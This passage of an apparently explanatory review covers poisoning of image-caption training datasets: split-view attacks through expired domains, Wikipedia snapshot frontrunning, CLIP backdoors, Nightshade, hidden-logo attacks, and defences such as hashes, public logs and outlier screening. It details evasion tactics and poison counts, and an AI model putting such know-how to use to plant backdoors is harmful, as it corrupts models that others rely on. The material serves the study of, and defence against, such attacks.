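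It is unlikely that 183 million addresses returned a new picture. A similarity of 0.99 corresponds to an angle of about 8 degrees between the embeddings, and resizing or recompressing a picture may be enough to cause that difference. The timing also suggests a technical cause. The count reached 175 million in the first five months but grew by only 8 million in the next four. If websites had been replacing their pictures at a steady rate, the second increase would have been much larger. Small differences in how LAION and Carlini's team prepared the images could explain most of the first count.

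The large number of false alarms makes a real attack hard to find. The team could examine only about one in a thousand of the domains with modified images. It chose the 700 with the most changes, which made it more likely to find a large takeover, but an attacker who needs 1,000 images could avoid notice by collecting them from many small domains.

The test could also miss an attack on a domain that the team did examine. An attacker might alter a picture so slightly that its similarity stays above 0.99, for example by adding a small trigger in one corner. An attack that began and ended between the two downloads, or started after August 2022, would leave no trace in the data. Because a server can send different files to different visitors, an attacker could also have sent poisoned images only to requests with img2dataset's browser signature.

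Checking for a change of owner filters out many harmless cases, but it also misses attacks by a website's original owner or by someone who has hacked the site. The study found no evidence of an attack on CC3M or LAION-400M up to 2022. It would probably have detected a large and careless attack, but it cannot exclude a small one by someone who tried to avoid detection.

### Frontrunning a scheduled snapshot

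An attacker who can control a page only briefly may still be able to poison a dataset by changing the page just before it is copied. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning and studied it on Wikipedia, where anyone can edit an article but other editors soon remove most vandalism. Developers usually train on snapshots of Wikipedia, which its operators make on the 1st and 20th of each month. The programs that make the English snapshot copy articles in a fixed order and at a nearly constant speed, so an attacker can predict when they will reach a given article from how long they took to reach it last time. Most predictions were correct to within about 30 minutes. If the attacker edits the article shortly before that time, the snapshot keeps the edit permanently, even if an editor soon removes it from the live page. Using the prediction errors and records of how quickly editors undo changes,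 Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles. For 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. The team made no edits to test this, and the figures assume that Wikipedia does not block the attacker or limit the number of edits. It probably would if someone tried the attack on that scale, but a few targeted edits would be much less conspicuous.

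### Evidence since 2022

Nobody appears to have repeated the count of expired domains for LAION-5B or made one for CommonPool. As of October 2026, nobody has publicly reported a confirmed split-view attack on an image dataset either. Since few people seem to have looked, the lack of reports is only weak evidence that no attacks have happened.

The closest recent figure comes from Hong and colleagues' check of CommonPool in April 2025. Of the 2.7 million links that failed, 1.5 million, or about 12% of the sample, were on websites that were no longer available. The share on domains an attacker could buy may be smaller, because a website can be offline while its owner still pays for the name, and a reseller may already have bought it. If one in a hundred of those images were on a buyable domain, an attacker could control 0.12% of the sample, more than the share of COYO-700M that was available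 for $1,000 on its release day.

The evidence of deliberate contamination is firmer for text data. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines tools that opponents of generative AI use against AI companies' crawlers. These include Poison Fountain, which supplies text and computer code with deliberate errors, and "tarpits", which trap a crawler in an endless series of generated pages. The team found eight public websites that Reddit users had described as serving such material and searched for them in Common Crawl, the archive from which LAION took its links. Three appeared in the crawls of January to June 2026, with 564 different documents between them. One tarpit page from early 2025 was also in FineWeb, a published dataset for training language models.

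All three websites belonged to the developers of the tools, and 564 documents is a tiny fraction of an archive of billions of pages. But the documents entered the archive without anyone having to wait for a domain to expire. The pages were already misleading when the crawler first collected them, so the curator and later users saw the same content. Comparing a later download with a hash recorded at collection would therefore miss the problem, although it would detect a split-view attack.

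Two other projects found further ways for text to enter training data. The Digital Forensic Research Lab, which investigates disinformation, audited Common Crawl and found material from the pro-Russian Pravda network (*Pravda in the pipeline*, 2026). In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues showed that text in public comments can reach the training data of language models, so an attacker need not own the website. Neither project covers images, and an image dataset built from alt text would not normally include comments.

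For images, the nearest equivalent may be Nightshade, a tool that lets artists subtly alter their pictures to disrupt models that train on them. According to Zhang and colleagues, people downloaded it 250,000 times within five days of its release in January 2024. An artist whose work is listed in LAION-5B could replace the original file on their own website with a Nightshade version at the same address. Later downloaders would receive a different image from the one LAION indexed. This would be split-view poisoning, but the artist would not need to buy a domain. Carlini and colleagues' 2022 search would not have flagged the change, because the website would still have the same owner. Zhang and colleagues traced only text and code, so it is unknown how many listed images artists have replaced in this way.

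## What a small number of poisoned images can do to a model

An attacker who replaces 1,000 images in LAION-400M changes about one in every 400,000 image-caption pairs. This can be enough to make a model misclassify a chosen image, because almost none of the other pairs affect what the model learns about that particular image. For example, the dataset contains many photographs of lighthouses, but probably not the one that the attacker wants a model to mistake for an apple.

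Researchers have studied attacks with three aims. Targeted misclassification makes a model give the wrong label to one image the attacker chose in advance. A backdoor makes it give the wrong label to any image that contains a trigger, which is a pattern chosen by the attacker. Concept corruption makes an image generator produce the wrong subject, such as a cat when someone asks for a dog, even though the prompt contains no trigger.

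### How repeated pairing moves an embedding

CLIP's training program takes the pairs in batches and compares every image in a batch with every caption. For a batch of *N* pairs, let *u*ᵢ be the embedding of image *i* and *v*ᵢ the embedding of its caption, both scaled to length 1 so that their product is the cosine similarity. The contrastive loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

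$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{u_i\cdot v_j/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{u_j\cdot v_i/\tau}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability that the model would pick the right caption for image *i* out of all the captions in the batch. The second is the probability that it would pick the right image for caption *i*. The temperature, τ, controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect these probabilities. Suppose τ is 0.1 and the batch has only two pairs. If the chair photograph has a similarity of 0.3 to its own caption and 0.2 to the other one, the first fraction is 0.73. Training can raise this fraction by increasing the 0.3 or lowering the 0.2.

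The change to *u*ᵢ that reduces the first term fastest points in the direction

$$v_i-\sum_{j=1}^{N} p_{ij}\,v_j$$

where *p*ᵢⱼ is the probability that the model currently gives to caption *j* for image *i*. The image's embedding moves towards its own caption and away from a weighted average of the captions in the batch. (Training adjusts the model's internal weights and not the embedding itself, so the real movement follows this direction only approximately.) As *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2023) points out, a poisoned image also moves away from other pictures of the same kind.

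Now suppose that the lighthouse photograph appears 1,000 times, each time with a different caption that contains the word "apple". One is "Green Apple Chair" and another describes an apple pie. Each caption's embedding is the average of all 1,000, *a*, plus a remainder, *r*ₖ:

$$v_k=a+r_k,\qquad \sum_{k=1}^{1000}v_k=1000\,a$$

The remainders, which reflect chairs, pies and so on, cancel out, leaving 1,000 pulls towards what the captions have in common, which is mainly apples. The effect shows up in zero-shot classification, where CLIP labels an image by comparing its embedding with those of texts such as "a photo of an apple" and picking the most similar. If the lighthouse image's embedding has moved far enough, CLIP labels the image "apple".

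Training could also reduce the loss by moving the captions' embeddings towards the photograph's, which would not help the attacker. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, argue that varied captions make this less likely, because changing the embedding of one image is simpler than changing those of many different texts. According to *TraceGuard* (2026), poisoned samples reinforce the same target, while clean pairs spread their effects over many concepts.

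### Experiments on CLIP

Carlini and Terzis were the first to study poisoning and backdoors in models that learn from images and captions together. Comparable backdoor attacks on earlier models needed about 1% of the training data on average, which would be 4 million images for OpenAI's CLIP.

"Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning" describes targeted attacks on CLIP models trained on CC3M, which has 3 million image-caption pairs, and on 15 million captioned Flickr photographs from YFCC. Each attack added a few poisoned pairs to make the model give a randomly chosen image a wrong label, picked at random from 1,000. With three poisoned pairs in CC3M, the attack succeeded about 40% of the time, measured over 32 models. With 15 poisoned pairs in YFCC, it succeeded 20% of the time.

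A backdoor took more poisoned images than an attack on a single picture, probably because the model has to learn a pattern that recurs in many different pictures instead of memorising one. The attack worked half the time with 300 poisoned images in CC3M, or 0.01% of the dataset. The trigger was a checkerboard patch that covered less than 1% of the picture. In a model with the backdoor, two unrelated images with the patch had a typical cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.1 without it. None of the poisoned models was significantly less accurate on ordinary images, so a standard accuracy test would not have revealed the attacks.

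In those experiments, the attacker could choose the captions, which someone who takes over expired domains cannot do. LAION-400M is also more than 100 times the size of CC3M. To test whether poisoning still works under these conditions, Carlini and colleagues replaced some of the images in their local copy of LAION-400M and left every caption unchanged. For each of two tests, the replaced images came from domains that they could have bought for a total of $1,000 or less. They then trained one OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 model on the dataset, using 16 A100 GPUs, batches of 3,072 pairs and 32 passes through the data.

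The first test measured misclassification. For each of ten labels, such as "apple", the team took 1,000 pairs with that word in the caption and replaced their images with one unrelated picture. The 1,000 pairs for each label make up 0.00025% of the dataset. (The paper's appendix misplaces the decimal point and gives 0.000025%.) After training, the model gave the attacker's label to six of the ten pictures.

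The second test targeted the safety filter supplied with Stable Diffusion 1.4. This filter flags a picture if its CLIP embedding is too similar to that of any text on a list of unsafe concepts. Each of ten harmless pictures replaced 1,000 images in image-caption pairs that LAION's index tagged as unsafe. The filter then wrongly flagged the pictures in more than 90% of cases according to the paper's main text, but in nine of ten (90%) according to its appendix. An attacker could use this to make a filter block a competitor's product photograph.

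Each test used only ten pictures, so six successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between 26% and 88%, if each picture counts as an independent trial. All 20 attacks were also made on the same model, so its training data included 20,000 replaced images in total, or 0.005% of the data. Carlini and colleagues used 1,000 images in every attack, so it is unknown whether 100 would have been enough.

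### Corrupting a concept in an image generator

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion learn by removing noise from pictures, guided by the captions, rather than with the contrastive loss. A small number of poisoned images can affect them too, because any one subject makes up only a small part of the training data.

In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) measured how often individual nouns appear in the captions of LAION-Aesthetics, a subset of about 600 million image-caption pairs. More than 92% of the nouns each appear with less than 0.04% of the images, or 240,000. "Dragon" appears with 0.049% and "alien" with 0.0087%, or about 52,000 images. An attacker who wants to corrupt "alien" competes with those images and others on related subjects, not with all 600 million.

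The team attacked 121 concepts, including objects such as dogs and styles such as cubism, in four image generators. They trained one generator from scratch on 1 million image-caption pairs from Conceptual Captions. The other three, Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd, were already pretrained, and the team trained them further on 100,000 pairs from LAION.

The simplest attack pairs a picture of a cat with a caption about a dog. Nightshade uses a picture that looks like a dog to people, so it appears to match the caption, but the generator's image encoder represents it much like a picture of a cat.

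| Attack | Generator | Poisoned images per concept | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong captions | trained from scratch | 500 | 77% |
| | | 1,000 | 92% |
| Wrong captions | updated | 750 | 85% |
| | | 1,000 | over 90% |
| Nightshade | all four | 50 | 70–80% |
| | | 200 | over 84% |

The success rate is the share of generated pictures that a CLIP classifier assigned to a different concept, which was below 8% for clean models. Poisoning one concept also affected related ones. For example, poisoning "fantasy art" changed pictures of dragons. After 250 separate attacks on different prompts, Stable Diffusion XL could no longer produce meaningful pictures for any prompt.

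The small size of the updates helps explain these low numbers. About 0.1% of the pairs in LAION-Aesthetics concern dogs, so an update of 100,000 random pairs would include roughly 100 clean dog pictures, and a hundred Nightshade images would match that number. Training from scratch on the full 600 million pairs would include about 600,000 clean dog pictures.

LightShed, a later countermeasure, detects Nightshade's changes by their patterns, which are recognisable even if people do not notice them. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that LightShed first converts a picture into a representation that suppresses what the picture shows and amplifies the hidden pattern. It then estimates the changes and uses that estimate to score whether someone has altered the picture and to subtract the changes. A team that ran LightShed on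 its local copy could discard or clean the altered images before training, which would leave artists who rely on Nightshade less protected.

### Hidden logos and false captions

An attacker may also want an image generator to add something to its pictures that nobody requested. *Silent Branding Attack* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with company logos. In its scenario, the attacker blends a logo into the pictures of an attractive dataset without mentioning it in the captions. The attacker then uploads the dataset to a sharing site, where others download it to fine-tune their generators.

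The team fine-tuned Stable Diffusion XL on poisoned versions of two collections, one of pictures generated by Midjourney and one of tarot cards. The table gives the share of generated pictures that contained the logo, averaged over eight invented logos.

| Training images with the logo | Midjourney collection | Tarot collection |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10.5% | 14.3% |
| 50% | 25.6% | 21.3% |
| 100% | 45.0% | 39.7% |

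The attack needed far fewer poisoned images when it depended on a word in the prompt. If the logo appeared only on backpacks, poisoning 5% of the Midjourney collection put it in 48.5% of the pictures generated from backpack prompts, and poisoning 1% put it in 8.5%. In a web-scale dataset such as LAION-2B-en, 1% would be 23 million images, so the attack mainly threatens small shared collections.

Jang and colleagues also found that a second model produced the logo after they fine-tuned it on pictures from a poisoned one. A dataset that includes generated pictures, as MONET does, could pick up a logo this way. Attackers can also bypass datasets. In *Customization under Fire*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) hid harmful behaviour in the small add-on files that people share to customise generators.

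Captions written by a vision-language model, which Merchant and colleagues used for Re-LAION-Caption 19M, protect against a simple image swap. If a politician's portrait replaces a photograph of a chair, the captioning model will describe a politician, and the generator will not learn to connect the face with chairs. But an attacker may be able to make the captioning model describe pictures wrongly, which researchers call adversarial mislabelling. The generator then learns from the false captions. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) describes an attack through captioning models as an indirect way to poison generators without directly changing their training data.

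### Whether the number or the fraction matters

Larger datasets are safer against attacks that must poison a fixed fraction of the training data, because the attacker has to control more images, but not against attacks that need a fixed number of images.

The largest test of this question used language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training text, designed to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were not enough at any size, but with 250 the backdoor worked at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made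 up 0.00016% of the training text.

Experiments on images had similar results, but at a much smaller scale. Carlini and Terzis kept the number of poisoned images at 300 and varied the dataset from 50,000 to 3 million pairs. The backdoor stayed about equally strong, although the poisoned share fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With only 75 poisoned images, it weakened once the dataset grew beyond 1 million pairs. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) reports a test that kept the poisoned fraction fixed as the dataset grew. The attack's success rate rose quickly once there were enough poisoned pairs and then levelled off. If only the fraction mattered, the rate would have stayed the same.

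By contrast, Shan and colleagues found that corrupting a concept took proportionally more Nightshade images as they added clean images to the training data for their from-scratch generator. The number needed averaged 2% of the clean images related to the concept. If the same ratio held for the 600,000 dog pictures in LAION-Aesthetics, an attacker would need about 12,000 Nightshade images.

These findings are compatible. Ordinary pictures do not contain a backdoor's trigger, so adding more of them does not counteract the poisoned images, whereas adding clean pictures of dogs does counteract images that train a model to associate "dog" with cats. An attack's success probably depends on the number of poisoned images relative to the clean data on the same subject, not relative to the whole dataset. This would also explain why the logo attack needed so many images when it had no trigger, since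 every clean picture without a logo counteracts it.

Other results show that no single number applies everywhere:

- *Adjustable Text-Guided Backdoor Attacks with Natural-Word Triggers on Multimodal Pretrained Models* (2026) reports success rates that rise from nearly 0% to nearly 100% with up to 1,532 poisoned samples on a fashion dataset, but with at most ten on a medical one.
- In *Phantasia* (2026), an increase from 1,000 to 3,000 poisoned samples hardly changed the result of fine-tuning. Success stayed near 20% for captioning images and near 73% for answering questions about them.
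- *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes an attack on fine-tuned language models that depended on the percentage of poisoned samples and not on their number.

Apparently no one has tested whether the number of poisoned images needed to attack an image model stays nearly constant as the dataset grows to web scale. Carlini and Terzis varied the dataset size only up to 3 million pairs, and the LAION-400M experiment used only one size.

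### The effect of later training and filtering

Only the LAION-400M experiment trained an image model on hundreds of millions of pairs. Most of the attacks on generators modified existing models, so the poisoned images came at the end of training. In a real dataset, they might come much earlier. Stable Diffusion, for instance, was trained for another 740,000 steps between v1-1 and v1-4, and it is unknown whether a concept corrupted in v1-1 would have stayed corrupted.

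Souly and colleagues tested how long a backdoor lasts in a language model. They trained the model to switch from English to German after a trigger, then trained it on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned text into the earlier data. They compared only three mixtures and drew no general rule from them.

Training a new classifier on a poisoned CLIP model's embeddings does not reliably remove the effect of the poisoning, even when the new training labels are correct. Carlini and Terzis tested this with 50,000 correctly labelled images. Every targeted attack that had worked in zero-shot classification also worked on the new classifier, but some backdoors that had worked in zero-shot classification failed.

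Filtering helps most against crude attacks. A team that recalculated CLIP scores on its local copy would probably reject a picture of a lighthouse captioned "Green Apple Chair", and a search for duplicates would find a picture that appears 1,000 times. But Carlini and Terzis warn that such cleaning programs remove accidental errors and are not built to stop someone trying to evade them.

The logo attack is harder to filter out because each picture still matches its caption. In the Midjourney collection, adding a logo changed the CLIP score by only 0.008 on average. Jang and colleagues mixed 25 poisoned pictures with 25 originals, and neither human reviewers nor OpenAI's GPT-4o detected many of the poisoned ones. GPT-4o did detect the logo when the team gave it several pictures at once and asked about the whole set. This method takes a lot of computing, and the team left a more efficient version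 for future work.

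## How downloaded images are verified and screened

A team that has downloaded a dataset needs to know whether each image is the one the curator indexed and whether training on it would do harm. If a furniture shop has since saved its chair photograph at a smaller size, the file has changed but is harmless. An image that someone poisoned before LAION indexed it may be unchanged since then and still do damage. Hashes can show whether a file has changed, but detecting harm requires methods that examine what a model learns from the images.

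### Checking a file against its SHA-256 hash

SHA-256 is a cryptographic hash function that turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Carlini and colleagues recommend it as the defence against split-view poisoning. For the row with the caption "Green Apple Chair", the check would work as follows:

1. The curator downloads the photograph, computes the hash of the file exactly as it arrived, and adds the hash to the row.
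2. Months or years later, a team's downloader requests the same address and computes the hash of whatever file comes back. It has to do this before it shrinks the image, because shrinking changes the file.
3. The downloader compares the two hashes. If they are identical, it keeps the pair. If they differ at all, it discards the pair.

Someone who buys an expired domain can put any picture at an address listed in the dataset, but nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same SHA-256 hash as the original. The replacement would fail a hash check, so the most the attacker can do is make the image-caption pair drop out of the dataset. At 32 bytes each, the hashes for all of LAION-5B would take up about 187 gigabytes, compared with several hundred terabytes for the images.

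However, the check doesn't distinguish tampering from the resizing and recompression that many websites do automatically. Carlini and colleagues' comparison of CC3M files from 2018 and 2023 shows how many usable images a strict check would reject.

| CC3M images | Number | Share of the index |
|---|---|---|
| Listed in the index | 3.3 million | 100% |
| Still online in 2023 | 2.9 million | 88% |
| Online and identical to the 2018 file | 1.1 million | 33% |
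| Online but changed | 1.8 million | 55% |

A team that ran the check in 2023 would have discarded 1.8 million of the 2.9 million CC3M images it received (62%), leaving a third of the original dataset for training. Nearly all of this loss would have been unnecessary. About 34,000 CC3M images were on expired domains in 2022, so even if an attacker had replaced all of them, the check would have discarded more than 50 images for each one replaced.

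A team that downloads a dataset soon after its release, rather than five years later, would presumably lose far fewer images. The loss may also be uneven, because websites that process pictures automatically would largely disappear from the dataset, while those that never change their old files would remain.

### Perceptual hashes

A perceptual hash lets the downloader keep more of the images that have changed harmlessly. One simple version shrinks the picture to an 8 by 8 grid of grey squares and records whether each square is lighter or darker than the average, which gives 64 bits. A resized copy of the chair photograph has almost the same pattern of light and dark, so only a few bits differ. The downloader accepts the image if fewer than a set number of bits differ.

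This tolerance also helps an attacker. Many different pictures share the same 64-bit hash, and the method for computing it is public, so an attacker can adjust the pixels in a picture of a lighthouse until its hash is close enough to the chair's. Carlini and colleagues conclude that perceptual hashes would preserve more of the dataset but would not meaningfully prevent their attack.

A backdoor may not need such adjustments. Suppose the attacker adds a patch of 16 by 16 pixels to a 224 by 224 version of the original photograph. Each square of the grid covers 28 by 28 pixels, so the patch overlaps at most four squares. A check that tolerates five or six differing bits would probably accept the altered photograph as a harmless new version of the original.

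### Which datasets publish image hashes

Carlini and colleagues told the curators of all ten datasets in their study about the attack and suggested adding SHA-256 hashes. They report that six now include them: CC3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. However, they mark all six in their table of datasets as having no cryptographic hash of the images, and note that LAION-5B's hashes cover only the text of the link and caption. The most likely explanation is that the table describes the datasets as first released and the text describes later additions.

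LAION's documents confirm only part of this. Schuhmann and colleagues list no image hash among the columns of the 2022 release. *LAION Translated*, which presents a version of the dataset with captions translated into English, defines the "Hash" column as a hash of the address and caption.

In *Releasing Re-LAION-5B*, LAION (2024) says that it computed image hashes later, in March 2023, in response to Carlini and colleagues' study, and then used them to compare the dataset with lists of known illegal images. *Releasing Re-LAION-5B* names two older hash functions, MD5 and SHA-1, but does not mention SHA-256 or say that the Re-LAION-5B files contain the hashes. The Hugging Face page for the safer English part has no dataset card, which would normally describe the columns.

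| Dataset | Hash of the image |
|---|---|
| PubFig, FaceScrub | cryptographic |
| CommonPool | SHA-256 |
| CC3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M | SHA-256 added later, according to Carlini and colleagues |
| LAION-5B | none among the 2022 columns; SHA-256 added later, according to Carlini and colleagues |
| Re-LAION-5B | LAION has MD5 and SHA-1 hashes; unclear whether the files include them |
| COYO-700M | perceptual only |
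| VGG Face, MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb, OBELISC | none, according to Carlini and colleagues |

LAION's hashes from March 2023 probably describe what the links returned some time after the original collection, because LAION had finished collecting the images more than a year earlier and had not kept the raw data. If someone had replaced an image in between, its hash would match the replacement. This was less of a risk for CommonPool, whose curators had downloaded every image in the index before releasing it.

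MD5 and SHA-1 are weaker than SHA-256 because researchers can make pairs of different files that share a hash. This doesn't help someone who buys an expired domain, because they would have to match a hash that already exists. But a website's original owner could prepare two images with the same hash, show the harmless one to the curator and switch to the other later.

Published hashes protect users only if the downloader checks them against the downloaded images. PubFig and FaceScrub, two collections of celebrity faces, have no official downloader, so people use scripts written by others. For each dataset, Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular scripts and found only one that could verify the hashes. The FaceScrub script did so by default, while the PubFig script required the user to run a separate program.

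For larger datasets, Carlini and colleagues added a verification option to img2dataset. Users must turn it on and specify which column of the index holds the hashes. By default, img2dataset computes the SHA-256 hash of each file it receives and stores it with the local copy, so a team that skipped verification can later compare its files with a published list or with another team's. Carlini and colleagues have published backup hash lists for the datasets for which they had original or nearly original files.

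LAION argues that comparing hashes keeps unknown images out of any training set a team assembles from Re-LAION-5B, but this is true only if the team has the hashes and turns verification on.

### Archived images and public logs

Curators could ensure that every user gets the same images by distributing the images directly. Carlini and colleagues call this the simplest defence, but consider it unrealistic for most existing datasets because of the cost, privacy and copyright problems that led curators to publish links instead.

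Public Domain 12M distributes the images themselves and avoids most of the copyright problem by using public-domain pictures. However, it has only 12 million images, about 0.2% of the number in LAION-5B. Larger collections are expensive to store and transfer. If LAION-5B's images took up 300 terabytes, a user with a connection of 1 gigabit per second would need four weeks to download them, and the curator would have to send that much data to every user.

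An archive also creates more work for the curator. Deleting a picture from a website does not remove it from the archive, so the curator has to receive and carry out a separate removal request.

Checking hashes is reliable only if the index that contains them has not been altered. Someone who broke into the curator's website could change the hashes along with the links, or give an altered index to a few chosen users. To address this, Carlini and colleagues suggest a public log like those used in web security. Companies that issue the certificates by which browsers recognise genuine websites record them in public logs, where anyone can look for certificates that should not exist.

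A dataset's curator could hash every row, then hash those hashes in pairs, and repeat until only one hash remained. This final hash depends on every row in the index, and the curator would record it in a log that people can add to but not delete from. A user could recompute the final hash from the index they received and compare it with the logged one. To prove that one row belongs to the logged index, the curator would have to supply only the 33 or so hashes along the path from that row to the final hash, about 1 kilobyte, even for 5.85 billion rows.

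Such a log would show that all users received the same index, if independent people ran copies of the log and monitored it for inconsistencies. It would show that the links still return the right images only if the rows included image hashes. A permanent public record of every row would also preserve links to illegal or private images after the curator had removed them, though recording only hashes would largely avoid this. Carlini and colleagues proposed similar logs for the downloader's program code, in case someone adds a malicious component to it, but they did not build either kind of log.

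None of these measures helps if an image was already poisoned when the curator first visited the website. Carlini and colleagues mention a possible test for this case: trust an image-text pair only if it appears on many different websites. An attacker would then have to control many websites instead of one. But the rule would also exclude many legitimate images that appear on only one website, as a shop's photograph of its own chair might.

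### Finding poisoned images by their neighbours

Another approach is to train a model on the suspect data and see where it places each image in its embedding space. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, found that CLIP models group backdoor images in a region far from the clean ones. This happens because all the backdoor images contain the trigger and no clean image does.

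Their method processes the dataset in random batches of 2,048 image-caption pairs. For each image, it finds the 16 nearest embeddings among the other images and captions in the batch. If 0.01% of the dataset's images are poisoned, a batch contains 0.2 poisoned images on average. A poisoned image is therefore usually the only one in its batch, so its 16 nearest neighbours are clean images and captions that are far from it in embedding space.

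Distance alone can mislead, because some ordinary subjects are rare and have few close neighbours too. Huang and colleagues therefore also used scores that compare an image's surroundings with those of its neighbours. One of them, the simplified local outlier factor, is

$$\mathrm{SLOF}_k(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(q)}\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

Here *q* is the embedding of the image under test, *N*ₖ(*q*) is the set of its *k* nearest neighbours, and *d*ₖ is the distance from a point to its own *k*-th nearest neighbour. With *k* = 16, if the chair photograph's 16th neighbour is 0.5 away and each of its neighbours also has its own 16th neighbour 0.5 away, the score is 1. If an image with a trigger has its 16th neighbour 0.9 away and its neighbours have theirs 0.45 away, the score is 2. A more elaborate version, dimensionality-aware outlier detection (DAO), also accounts for how quickly the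 number of points grows with distance around each neighbour.

The team poisoned CC3M in several ways and trained ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 image encoders. The table gives results for DAO. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 50% is no better than guessing. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean images flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the poisoned ones.

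| Attack | ResNet-50: AUC | ResNet-50: false alarms | ViT-B/16: AUC | ViT-B/16: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 99.86% | 0.28% | 95.27% | 30.33% |
| Small patch, only on images whose captions already fit | 97.06% | 11.45% | 70.82% | 79.76% |
| Faint overlay of another picture | 99.88% | 0.03% | 84.50% | 71.68% |
| Three triggers with different target labels | 98.76% | 4.30% | 86.81% | 55.10% |
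| One image repeated with many captions | 99.96% | 0.06% | 98.16% | 6.82% |

Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when poisoned images are rare. Huang and colleagues obtained only 2.3 million pairs from CC3M because many links were dead. A patch attack on 0.01% of those pairs meant about 230 poisoned images. A threshold that caught 95% of them would also have flagged some 6,400 clean images, or 29 for every poisoned image caught. The same false-alarm rate would flag 16 million clean images in a dataset the size of LAION-5B.

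The attack in the second row is the hardest to detect, and it suits an attacker who controls only the images. To make the model label anything with the patch as a banana, the attacker adds the patch to photographs whose captions already mention bananas. These images still resemble other pictures of bananas, which probably keeps their embeddings closer to clean ones. With ResNet-50, the threshold that catches 95% of the roughly 1,600 poisoned images would also flag about 263,000 clean ones. The detector did much worse with ViT-B/16, although the attack succeeded only 19% of the time on that model.

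Huang and colleagues suggest always using ResNet-50 for the screening, even if the team ultimately wants a different encoder. The best score also varied, so a team that doesn't know which trigger to expect cannot know which score will work best. On ViT-B/16, plain distance to the 16th neighbour detected the faint overlay with 0.07% false alarms, against 71.68% for DAO.

### Removing the suspects and training again

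A team can use the scores without inspecting any images by deleting the highest-scoring ones. Huang and colleagues removed 10% of each poisoned version of CC3M and trained a new model on the rest. The patch attack's success rate fell from 100% to zero, and the rate for the version with fitting captions fell from 95% to zero. A trigger that imitates a photo filter still worked 9.6% of the time, and the three triggers with different targets still worked 15% of the time. In further tests, removing 5% of the images was enough for most triggers, and removing 1% was enough for the patch.

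Removing 10% of the pairs means deleting about 230,000 to get rid of 230 poisoned ones, but this hardly affected the models' accuracy. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image classification, fell from 17.0% to 16.2% with the patch attack and rose slightly with four of the nine attacks. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the many useless pairs in CC3M, which the method also finds. The models were small and had low accuracy to begin with, so the experiment does not show that a large model would lose as little.

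According to the paper's abstract, a dataset like CC3M can be cleaned in 15 minutes on four A100 graphics processors, but this covers only the scoring. The method first needs a model trained on the suspect data, which takes about 100 processor hours for CC3M, and then a second training run on the remaining data. If the time for scoring and for training the first model grew in proportion to the number of pairs, LAION-5B would need about 2,500 processor hours for the scoring and 250,000 for the first model, though teams usually make fewer passes through larger datasets. The older methods in the comparison took 4.1 and 11.2 hours to score CC3M.

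Huang and colleagues repeated the detection test on two larger datasets, Conceptual 12M and RedCaps, the latter collected from Reddit. Most attacks remained easy to detect, but the AUC for the patch with fitting captions dropped to about 90% on both. All their attacks poisoned at least 0.01% of the data. Carlini and colleagues poisoned 0.00025% of LAION-400M for each picture whose label they changed, a share 40 times smaller. Rarity should help a method that looks for isolated images, but a picture repeated so rarely may also move less far from others of its kind. Huang and colleagues did not test this.

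### An unintentional backdoor in CC3M

When Huang and colleagues applied the same scores to CC3M without adding poisoned data, they found that many of the highest-scoring images contained only a notice such as "this image is no longer available". Websites had replaced the original pictures with these notices, and the downloader had stored them with the old captions. Hashes of the original images, recorded in 2018, would have exposed the replacements.

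They also found a group of 798 similar pictures of birthday cakes with number-shaped candles, all with the same caption. The group made up about 0.03% of the dataset and was larger than the 300 images that Carlini and Terzis needed for a backdoor in CC3M. If the pictures were in the dataset from the start, as seems likely, they would all pass a hash check.

To find out whether models had learned the cakes as a trigger, the team used a program to adjust one of the pictures. The program searched for a pattern that, when pasted over part of any photograph, moved the photograph's embedding close to that of the cake caption, while covering as little of the photograph as possible. On the team's own CC3M model, the resulting pattern worked on 92.4% of ImageNet test images. On a public OpenCLIP model trained on Conceptual 12M, a pattern found the same way worked on 98.9%.

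A search of this kind can find a pattern that fools a model even where no backdoor exists. As a control, Huang and colleagues ran the search twice with the caption "a photo of great white shark", and the patterns worked 45.4% and 13.1% of the time. The difference supports their interpretation, but the comparison is not quite fair because the cake search began with a picture of a cake, while the shark searches began with random values. The team also tried only one other subject. They counted cake pictures only in CC3M, not in Conceptual 12M, so the link between those pictures and the OpenCLIP model is an inference.

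The practical danger is small because the pattern only makes a model recognise a birthday cake. But if the interpretation is right, repetition on the web can create a backdoor without an attacker, and at least one released model already contains such a backdoor.

### Training that tolerates poisoned pairs

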